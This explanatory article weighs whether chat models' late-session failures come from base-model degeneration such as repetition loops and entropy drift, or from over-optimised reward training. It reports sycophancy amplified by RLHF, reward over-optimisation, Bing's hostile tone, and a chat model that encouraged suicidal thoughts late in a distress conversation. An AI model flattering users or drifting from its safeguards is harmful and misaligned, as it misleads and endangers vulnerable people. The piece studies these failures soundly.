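# Long-generation degeneration in base language models as a baseline for failures in long chat sessions

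## Base models, chat models and the use of a baseline

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. A chat model is a base model that has gone through post-training, which is further training that makes it answer as an assistant in conversation. A base model that continues from more and more of its own output tends to repeat itself or lose its thread, which is called long-generation degeneration. A chat model may have late-session failures, where it behaves worse late in a conversation than it did early on. It is an open question how far late-session failures are long-generation degeneration in another setting. The answer matters in practice because the remedy would be shorter contexts if the cause is length, but different training if the cause is training.

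A chat model may behave well for fifty turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it) and then, at turn two hundred, endorse a plan it would have questioned at turn five. The cause could be its post-training or the length of the session. The transcript alone cannot show which, because it comes from a model that was post-trained and a session that was long. It would help to compare the session with a baseline, which is a run of the same model from before its post-training, taken to the same length under conditions as close as possible to those of the session.

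Two companies have described failures of this kind in their own products. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, from February 2023, reviewed the first days of a chat version of the Bing search engine. It reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft suggested that a very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model at times takes on the tone of the person asking. Soon afterwards, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced that Microsoft would cap sessions at five turns and clear the context after each session. The cap would help under almost any explanation, so it provides little evidence about the cause.

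The other, more serious case concerns users in acute distress. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, a model correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks its own rules. The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported OpenAI's claim that an updated model was over 95 per cent reliable even in longer, harder conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes for risk that emerges over time. Neither of the original statements gives a failure rate by turn or compares the product with its base model.

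### How a model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written $p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$. In pretraining, the main phase of training, developers run the model over trillions of tokens and adjust it to lower the log loss. This loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually came next, and it has no term for truth or helpfulness.

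To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. After a short prompt and a few thousand tokens of continuation, nearly all of the context is the model's own output, whereas in pretraining the model learned to continue text from other sources.

The rule for picking each token is chosen separately from the model and affects long runs a good deal. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. A temperature $T$ replaces each probability $p_i$ with one proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 gives about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Truncation removes the least likely tokens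 before the draw. With the original probabilities, a rule that keeps the smallest set of tokens with a total probability of at least 0.9 would drop the third candidate and give the other two probabilities of two thirds and one third.

Many services also offer penalties on tokens that have already appeared. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which tests a way of stopping verbatim loops, lists the repetition, presence and frequency penalties as the controls that interfaces most commonly expose. So a chat service with a penalty switched on and a base model under greedy decoding differ in how much they will repeat, even apart from any differences in their training.

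The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a window of about 65,000 tokens for the open models of that name. If each exchange takes 300 tokens, two hundred exchanges take 60,000 tokens and just fit in that window. When a session outgrows the window, the service has to drop or condense the early part, so the model may not have the full transcript at the two-hundredth exchange.

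A chat model also receives its conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout of special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the two kinds of model and notes that the base model has no chat template, so experimenters have to give it a conversation as plain text to complete. A base model will often continue past its own reply and write the user's next message unless something stops it.

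### From base model to chat model

Post-training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token prediction on example conversations with the kind of reply the developers want. Preference optimisation comes next. Given two replies to the same prompt, it raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate model to score replies. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, and training makes those with high scores, or rewards, more probable. The reward may come from a reward model fitted to human comparisons or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

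Olmo 3 went through all of these stages, and its developers released the intermediate checkpoints. They pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, added 100 billion tokens of selected material and then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the context, and applied SFT, DPO and RL. The order of post-training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows several open families through post-training, describes Apertus 1.5 8B as going from SFT to RL to DPO and then to a final alignment stage. It also includes a line of Olmo 3 in which RL is applied directly to the base model, without SFT.

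A recent base model may have seen a good deal of assistant-like text even before post-training. For example, Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the second phase of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for post-training. Some assistant habits in a baseline run could therefore come from base training.

### Two explanations of late failures

On the reward account, late-session failures arise because post-training optimised a reward signal too far. The reward is a proxy for what people want, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which increasing the proxy reward lowers the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the best-known demonstration, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold score at first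 rose roughly with the square root of the model's divergence from its starting point, then fell as optimisation continued. If raters like agreement, a model over-optimised on their ratings will agree too readily, and a long conversation gives it many occasions to do so. The base model was not trained on that reward, so it should lack the failure or show it less.

"Show it less" is the safer prediction, for a reason that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out formally. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy in their sense is agreement with a user's false belief.) Let $p$ be the probability of an agreeing reply before optimisation. Optimisation multiplies the weight of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the push. The probability of agreement then changes by

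$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average multipliers of agreeing and of correcting replies, and $Z$ is the average over all replies. Suppose that $m_1$ is 3 and $m_0$ is 1. A model that agreed 30 per cent of the time will now agree about 56 per cent of the time, and one that agreed 1 per cent of the time will reach about 3. One that never agreed still never will. In this idealised setting the reward amplifies a tendency that the starting model already has, and so a little sycophancy in a base model is no refutation of the reward account.

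Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the context. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that the heads that carry a user's stated opinion forward already did so in the base model. The ten strongest of these heads in the post-trained model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads before post-training.

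To test how often reward models score agreement higher than correction, Shapira and colleagues sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of prompts containing a false belief, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large samples increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. But the model they sampled from in that test had already been instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't measure what SFT contributed, and the exchanges were only a turn or two long.

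Explaining failures at turn two hundred by an over-optimised reward takes a further assumption. Perhaps each slightly too agreeable reply, once in the context, makes the next one more agreeable, or perhaps the reward mostly scored short exchanges and did little to shape long ones. OpenAI's phrase about safety training that degrades suggests instead that post-training has less effect as the session grows. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) argue for a version of this in *The Assistant Axis*, where they write that post-training moves a model towards the character of a helpful assistant but "only loosely tethers" it there. The same bad reply could result from too much training pressure in the wrong direction or from post-training that has too little lasting effect.

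The alternative to the reward account is that any model, even one trained without reward, will degrade if it works from its own output for long enough, because each small error or mannerism becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which repeated paraphrasing of a text settled into a cycle of two versions. Wang and colleagues attributed the cycle to the self-reinforcing character of next-token prediction, which base and chat models share.

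This rival explanation is often phrased as a claim about length, but a long session contains both many tokens and many of the assistant's earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answer 729 turns from logged conversations with real users, and a second model flagged 104 of the answers for "context pollution", meaning that an error or habit from an earlier assistant reply had carried over into the new one. For the 96 cases in the three most common categories, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated filler of the same length and generated the answers again, and none of the new answers showed the problem.

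That is evidence against token count alone as the cause of these particular errors. It is weaker than it looks, because a bug can hardly carry over from earlier code once that code is gone. An experiment on a chat model also doesn't show whether a base model would do the same. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), which put yes-or-no questions to three models in conversations of varying length, calls the evidence on length itself "scant" and found that the effect differed from model to model.

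### What a baseline has to hold fixed

A good baseline for a chat session is the chat model's own base model, run to the same number of tokens with the same decoding settings and starting text. Nobody outside the companies can do this for Bing and ChatGPT, because their base models are not public. It is possible with open families such as Olmo, but those models are smaller than the ones in the reported cases. The user is harder to match. A chat session receives new human text at every turn and a base model generating alone receives none, so the two differ in more than training. The base model can instead continue a plain-text transcript with the user's messages inserted, although it would still lack the chat template. If only the chat model failed under these conditions, that would give the reward account some support, and similar failures in both models would weaken it, but neither result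 would be decisive.

Failures in base models and chat models can be alike in form, direction or content. Form is the pattern of the text, whatever its subject, such as a loop in which the same sequence keeps repeating. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta, which fell into a short cycle and used only 45 distinct tokens in a run of 2,048. A model that other developers had trained further from it, to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, used 311. A chat model that praises a user's bad plan in new, well-written sentences has a different form of failure from the looping base model, however long both have been running.

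Direction is whether a measured quantity rises or falls as the text grows, so a claim about direction is meaningful only if it names the quantity. In a run that falls into a loop, repetition rises and entropy per step, the model's average uncertainty about its next token, falls. In a run that becomes incoherent, entropy per step may rise, even though the text is also getting worse. A chat model's rate of agreement with the user is a third quantity. If it rises over a session, a rising repetition rate in the base model does not count as the same change merely because both rates increase.

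Comparing an entropy curve from a model's own output with one from someone else's text can mislead, because they are different measurements. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), five chat models processed their own and each other's replies to the same 20 prompts, and every model's entropy was lowest on its own replies. The gap was near zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) at about 70 billion.

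Content is what the text says or does. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, and a simulated user in emotional distress, in which the model gradually moved away from its assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Counting repeated tokens would probably not detect this failure, because it is in the advice. The Bing sessions of 2023 may have involved failures of both form and content. Repetition is a failure of form that is familiar from base models, while the hostile or odd tone that users drew out of the system is a matter of content. A baseline could match one of these failures without matching the other.

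## Repetition loops

A base model that generates long text with little randomness in its decoding tends to fall into a repetition loop, where it produces the same or nearly the same sequence again and again. In a verbatim loop, the copies match token for token. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) includes a continuation of a text about a lunar crater in which the model writes that the crater is on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then repeats that sentence until the output ends.

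In a near-verbatim loop, the wording changes slightly with each repetition. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) reproduces a small model's work on a competition problem about letters sorted into pairs. The model kept writing that the resulting word was the two letters in order, or the two letters in alphabetical order, or the sorted pair, until the loop became verbatim.

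A patterned list repeats a sentence frame with different words filling it, as in "The town has a school. The town has a bakery. The town has a bridge." This can be good writing for a few lines, but becomes a failure when the list continues without adding anything.

The usual measure of repetition counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. In the version that Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, use, the score for a text of $L$ tokens is

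$$\text{rep-}n = 1-\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{L-n+1},$$

where the denominator is the total number of n-grams. Take the twelve words "the sea is calm the sea is calm the sea is calm", and treat each word as one token. They contain eleven pairs of neighbouring words but only four different pairs (the sea, sea is, is calm, calm the), so rep-2 is $1 - 4/11$, or about 0.64. Now take "the sea is calm the sky is dark the wind is cold". All eleven pairs differ and rep-2 is zero, although the pattern is obvious to any reader. So a low rep-n does not rule out a patterned list.

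The score also tends to rise with length in ordinary prose, because names and common phrases recur, so a fair comparison needs texts of equal length. Li and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type model (GPT-2 is a base model OpenAI released in 2019) on Wikipedia articles and had it write 128 tokens at a time with greedy decoding. Its rep-2 was 47 per cent, compared with under 4 per cent for the human text.

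Studies of severe loops often use a threshold instead. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if it contains the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. When they relaxed this to a run of 10 tokens appearing 10 times, the rate for one model rose from 4 to 49 per cent. They inspected the extra cases across their models and found nearly all were harmless, such as repeats of a formula that a solution needed. Loop rates from two studies are hard to compare unless the studies define a loop the same way.

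### How a loop sustains itself

Loops persist because each repetition of a sequence raises the probability of another, an effect called self-reinforcement. Suppose a sentence has occurred once in a text. If the model later reaches a point where that sentence could begin again, the context already contains an example of how it continues, so those words are more probable than they were the first time. If the model copies the sentence, the context then contains two identical examples, and a third copy becomes even more probable.

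Let $q$ be the probability that a model which has just finished a sentence writes the same sentence again. If $q$ never changed, the expected number of further copies would be $q + q^2 + q^3 + \dots = q/(1-q)$, which grows quickly as $q$ approaches 1. To take some invented values, the model would write about 0.4 further copies on average when $q$ is 0.3, 1.5 at 0.6, 9 at 0.9 and 32 at 0.97.

With self-reinforcement, one run can pass through all four values. For example, $q$ might be 0.3 after the sentence first appears, 0.6 after one repeat, 0.9 after two and 0.97 from then on. Seventy per cent of runs would then never repeat the sentence. About 16 per cent would reach three repeats ($0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.9$) and average about 32 more. The average over all runs would be nearly 6 repeats, almost all of them from the runs that reach three.

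The decoding rule has a large effect on whether a loop continues, because copying a 20-token sentence takes 20 choices. If the token that continues the copy has a probability of 0.95 each time, a sampler completes the sentence 36 per cent of the time, and any departure may break the loop. Greedy decoding completes it every time, because it always picks the most probable token.

Xu and colleagues measured self-reinforcement directly. They trained a base model of 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, fed it the same sentence 100 times in a row and recorded the probability it gave to each token in each copy. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. In all three sets, one earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of the tokens. The probabilities kept rising almost steadily as copies accumulated and then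 levelled off.

Even the random strings showed the effect, but probability rose faster and reached a higher maximum for sentences that were more probable at the start. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so a model's own output is especially prone to loops.

The experimenters supplied the copies themselves, so their curves show how a loop grows, not how often one starts. Xu and colleagues also discuss an earlier finding by He and colleagues that a model could write good text even when its prompt consisted of its own repetitive sentences. He and colleagues sampled the continuations, and a single unexpected token can break the repetition in a sampled run.

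If self-reinforcement drives the loops, weakening it should reduce them. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that pushed the probability of each copy towards half that of the previous copy. This removed most of the sentence loops but left a great deal of shorter repetition. Under greedy decoding, the share of repeated sentences fell from 14.5 to 2.9 per cent, and the share of repeated 4-grams fell from 44 to 22 per cent. In the human texts, 1.1 per cent of 4-grams and almost no sentences were repeated.

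### The attention heads that copy

Researchers understand part of the mechanism behind this copying. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers of attention. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and has just reached "Ada" again. In the earlier layer, a head at "Lovelace" records that the preceding token was "Ada". In the later layer, the induction head at the new "Ada" finds the position with that record and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

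*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) stresses that this kind of prediction works from patterns in the context, so it can apply to sequences unlike any in the training data. That would explain why Xu and colleagues saw self-reinforcement even in random strings. Each completed copy in a loop also adds another position with a matching record, and all these positions promote the same next token.

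It is less clear how much of a loop these heads account for. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. Switching off the strongest head clearly damaged copying in three models but had a weak or undetectable effect in the GPT-2 family. Switching off the same layer's MLP block, which processes each position separately, did about as much damage or more.

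*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models of the same size with a separate copying component had only four but copied better. So a model with few induction heads doesn't necessarily copy less.

Even without these heads, a model could plausibly keep repeating itself in nearly the same words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified another type of induction head that copies whole words by meaning. When they disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have reproduced exactly. The experiment examined copying in general, not repetition loops.

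Other work points to individual units in the MLP blocks that become active when text repeats. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that these units cluster in the same layers as induction heads in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, but saw no strong alignment in the Pythia and LLaMA models it tested. A survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), describes a theory that induction heads come to dominate the output over other heads and make the entropy of the next token collapse. It also reports that *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found two distinct mechanisms that sustain repetition, only one of which is the copying from context described here.

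A model also uses this mechanism to pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, so suppressing it can weaken that ability. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats it as an open question whether switching off neurons can reduce repetition without this harm.

### Where the tendency comes from

Self-reinforcement describes how a loop grows, and induction heads are one way a network could carry it out. Neither explains why a model trained on human writing would get stuck in loops. In Wikitext-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles that many of these experiments use, only about 0.02 per cent of sentences repeat the one before.

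Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, attributed repetition loops to decoding methods that search for the most probable text. They used the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and changed only the rule for picking tokens. Beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once to find a highly probable one, produced a news story that kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text, because tens of thousands of tokens are each improbable but together have a substantial chance of being drawn. They proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. They also found that human text moves constantly between probable and improbable words, while the looping text stayed highly probable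 throughout.

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) also found less repetition under nucleus sampling than under greedy decoding, though the differences were smaller than in earlier work. On one of its datasets, where a lower score means less repetition, GPT-2 scored 0.36 under greedy decoding and 0.19 under nucleus sampling, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.26 and 0.19. Changing the decoding rule clearly affects whether a run enters a loop, but the model still assigns the loop a high probability.

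Li and colleagues looked for the cause of repetition in the training data. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by rep-2, divided each dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and the rate in the output was often more than ten times the rate in the data.

To test this causally, Li and colleagues trained a model on the full data but randomly hid repeated n-grams from its attention. On the Wikipedia articles this cut rep-2 from 47 to about 10 per cent, whereas hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens cut it only to 38. Hiding repeated n-grams also made the model worse at predicting human text, raising perplexity (a measure derived from log loss, where lower is better) from 22 to 28, so learning from repetition is useful to some extent. When they masked earlier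 occurrences of words in a normally trained model, its predictions worsened most for words tied to the subject of the text. An article about generals will mention generals again, and a model that has learned this predicts the article better.

On this view, self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from ordinary repetition. When Li and colleagues tried the penalty devised by Xu and colleagues, it lowered the rate of repeated 4-grams only from 33 to 28 per cent. The two teams used different models and prompts, so the disagreement is hard to settle, but it makes the penalty seem a less dependable test of the cause.

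Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, suggest that repetition stems from the order in which a model learns. They trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 passages and tracked how often its top prediction was a token already in the context. Early in training this happened at about 90 per cent of positions, even when the context was human text. The rate fell as training went on. Developers would normally stop when predictions on new text begin to get worse, but at that point the model still predicted far more repeats than people write. Training further reduced the repetition but made the output less coherent.

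Guan and Huang then trained the same kind of model on three versions of the Wikipedia data and counted how many greedy continuations fell into loops. The share was 60 per cent with the original text, 96 per cent with examples made of 30 unrelated sentences, and under 2 per cent when the unrelated sentences also shared almost no words with their neighbours. They interpret this to mean that models learn repetitive patterns over longer distances than non-repetitive ones, so repetitive patterns dominate in a long text. The experiment supports Li and colleagues' explanation just as well, since the second version repeated more words than the original text (32 per cent of tokens had appeared in the preceding 128, compared with 12.5 per cent).

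In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that once a short span begins to repeat during generation, some attention heads lock onto the most recent text. In their account, the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for past tokens so that the model does not have to recompute them, then keeps the loop going. They gave two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, prompts designed to cause loops, such as an instruction to extract data from long news reports into a strict format. They decoded greedily for up to 2,500 tokens and varied only the rule for which past tokens stay in the cache.

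Between 93.5 and 100 per cent of runs looped with a full cache or with either of two existing rules for discarding cache entries. LoopGuard, the team's own rule, reduced the rate to between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent. When it detects signs of a loop, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache but keeps the start of the prompt and a sparse sample of the rest.

That is good evidence that loops depend on the model's continued access to the repeated text. It is much weaker evidence that the cache itself causes them, because a full cache only saves computation, and the model would write essentially the same thing without it. LoopGuard intervened nearly five times in an average run, which suggests that the models often began to repeat themselves again after a deletion.

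These explanations are more compatible than they seem because they concern different stages of the process. For example, hiding repeated words during training also removes examples from which a network would learn to copy, so the main experiment of Li and colleagues also fits an account based on copying heads. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) cites work by Aoyama and Wilcox in which the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determined whether induction heads formed.

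Training data is probably not the whole cause, though. Vera Zúñiga compared 17 pretrained models by giving each one two random tokens, adding its most probable next token, and then repeatedly continuing from only the last two tokens. Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are close in size and were trained on the same collection of text, but 43 per cent of starting pairs in Pythia ended in one token repeating forever, compared with 5 per cent in GPT-Neo. Real contexts are much longer than two tokens, however, and Vera Zúñiga stresses that this kind of comparison cannot refute a controlled experiment on training data.

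All of these candidate causes are present even in models trained without any reward, so over-optimised reward is not needed to explain a chat model's repetition late in a session.

### Looping after post-training

Post-training can change how often a model loops. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model, on three sets of instructions and responses. Before fine-tuning, its output had a rep-2 of 48 per cent. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public instruction set with a rep-2 of 5.5 per cent, lowered this to 15 per cent. Their own set, built from Wikipedia text and with a rep-2 of 10.3 per cent, raised it to 54 per cent, and a mixture of the two gave 42 per cent. Whether instruction training reduces repetition therefore depends on which texts the model learns to imitate. Alpaca and the Wikipedia set differ in more than their repetition rates, so the experiment can't show that repetition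 in the data was the only cause.

Pipis and colleagues studied reasoning models, which are chat models that write out long working before they answer. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per response, on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. All nine models looped at low temperature. Most of them had been trained by distillation, here meaning fine-tuning on another model's written reasoning. The table gives their looping rates at temperature 0.

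| Model | Training in reasoning | Responses with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Distilled from QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Distilled from QwQ-32B | 10% |
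| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fine-tuned on o3-mini output | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | The same, then light reinforcement learning | 45% |

Pipis and colleagues also tested four instruction-tuned models without this reasoning training. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct hardly looped. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct looped more, but still less than the corresponding reasoning models. The comparison is slightly uneven because instruction-tuned models write shorter answers, which leaves less room for loops. To adjust for this, the researchers counted an answer as looping after 10 repeats instead of 20.

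One explanation is that loops come from errors in learning. Suppose the training text takes a productive step 70 per cent of the time and returns to an earlier step the other 30 per cent. A model that cannot distinguish the productive step from four other possible steps will spread the 70 per cent evenly, giving each of the five 14 per cent. Going back, at 30 per cent, is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding selects it every time.

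Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a small model that they trained from scratch to find paths through a network of points, using the same proportions. Under greedy decoding, it moved back and forth near the start and reached its goal in 5.5 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for picking a path at random. In a related experiment, making 0.1 per cent of the training examples pure loops was enough to teach the model self-reinforcement, meaning that the longer it had been looping, the closer its probability of going back came to 1.

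Results from the full-size models gave some support to this account. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 per cent of responses to hard problems and 13 per cent of responses to easy ones. Pipis and colleagues also took its looping attempt at the letter-pair problem, cut the text just before the final loop, and had OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there. The smaller model got stuck in all five of its attempts, while the teacher never did. Phi-4-reasoning and its variant instead looped more on easy problems, often because they found the answer and then kept writing that they were about to present it.

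Raising the temperature removed most of the loops in all of these models, although the smaller ones still wrote longer solutions than the larger ones. A chat service that samples at a moderate temperature will therefore have far less looping than the table shows. A base model under the same settings would probably loop less too, but over a long run it may fail through rising entropy instead.

Post-training can lower or raise the rate of looping, but the increases in these studies give little support to the reward account. Most of the models that looped heavily had learned by imitation. QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, looped far less than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has the same number of parameters, though their training data also differed. Adding a light round of reinforcement learning to Phi-4-reasoning made almost no difference. Pipis and colleagues tested no base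 models, so their rates cannot show whether reasoning models loop more than the models they started from. *Dancing Tokens* compared Llama 3.1 8B with a reasoning model built on it and found the base model more repetitive.

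## Rising uncertainty and incoherence as text grows longer

A base model can also fail in the opposite way to a repetition loop. When a program samples at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, the model tends to become less certain of each next token as its text grows, and the text makes less sense. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen, et al., 2019) gives an example from a model trained on news, which was continuing a press release about a company called Bluepoint Games. Within a paragraph, the name had changed to BlueKai and then BlueMountain, and the company's home had moved from Vancouver to Redwood City, California. The researchers had picked prompts on which this model wrote unusually long continuations, so the example doesn't show how common the failure is.

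### Entropy per step and log loss

The entropy of a next-token distribution is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is larger when the probability is spread over more tokens. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Raising $e$ to that power gives about 2.5, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty. Researchers report perplexity on this scale.

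Log loss depends on which token a person wrote. In the same example, it is 0.51 nats if the person wrote the first candidate and 2.30 if they wrote the third. If people choose the three tokens 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time at this point in the text, the average log loss is also 0.90, and the model is exactly as uncertain as it should be. If they choose them 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the time, the average rises to 1.26 and the model is overconfident. If they choose the first 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent, the average falls to 0.58 and the model is underconfident.

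Over a long text, the context matters too. Let $\hat p$ be the model's probabilities, $\hat Y$ a text that the model generates and $Y$ a text that a person wrote from the same prompt. The entropy per step and the log loss at step $t$ are

$$H_t=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \hat p(\hat Y_t\mid \hat Y_{<t})\right],\qquad L_t=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \hat p(Y_t\mid Y_{<t})\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many texts and $<t$ marks everything before step $t$. The same model scores both texts, but $H_t$ follows the model's own writing and $L_t$ follows a person's.

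In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) call a model entropy calibrated if its total entropy equals its total log loss. Their calibration error is the entropy $H_t$ minus the log loss $L_t$, each averaged over all steps. A positive error means that the model is more uncertain about its own text than its log loss on human text would justify.

Log loss on human text is a good reference because it hardly changes with position. Cao and colleagues found it mostly constant or slightly falling over 1,024 tokens, which fits an older principle that human writing carries information at a roughly constant rate. The usual explanation is that writers leave out what the context already makes obvious, so the remaining words stay about as hard to predict throughout the text. The flat curve doesn't prove the principle, because a model's log loss is only an upper bound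 on the text's true entropy, but a comparison with generated text only requires that the curve not rise.

### The first measurements

Braverman and colleagues prompted four models with passages of human text, sampled more than 500 continuations and measured the entropy at the 700th word. Two of the models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads. The table gives the results as perplexities.

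| Model | Training text | Log loss on human text | Entropy after 700 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 |

For GPT-2, this is a rise from about 3.2 to 4.1 nats. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training data, so the researchers used *New York Times* articles as the human text. News may be easier to predict than the web pages that GPT-2 imitates, which could explain part of the gap. It would not explain why entropy climbed as GPT-2's own text grew longer. The rise also appeared in both kinds of network, so it does not require attention heads.

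### How errors accumulate

A model that generates text continues its own output, which it never had to do in pretraining. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias and its result error accumulation. If the model samples a slightly odd word, the context becomes a little unlike the training data, so the next prediction is less reliable and another odd word is more likely. Log loss doesn't measure this effect because it scores each prediction separately, on a context that a person wrote.

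Braverman and colleagues worked out how large the effect could become. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average extra log loss per token that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. Over $t$ tokens, the total divergence between the model's texts and human texts is then $\varepsilon t$. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far the average of any bounded quantity can differ between the two sets of texts, and that limit grows with the square root of the divergence. As Cao and colleagues restate the bound, the entropy at step $t$ can deviate from the log loss by as much as

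$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\varepsilon t}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the deviation could reach $0.01 + 1 = 1.01$ nats at step 100 and $0.01 + 3.2 = 3.21$ nats at step 1,024. These deviations would multiply perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, by about 2.7 and 25.

These figures are a worst case. The original bound is even looser because it includes a factor of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which the restatement omits. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that factor is 10.8, so the original bound allows an average gap over either length of more than 10.8 nats, the entropy of picking tokens uniformly at random. Ahmed and Singh (2026) keep the factor in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* and point out that the bound becomes vacuous even when a model's $\varepsilon$ is as small as one over the length of the text.

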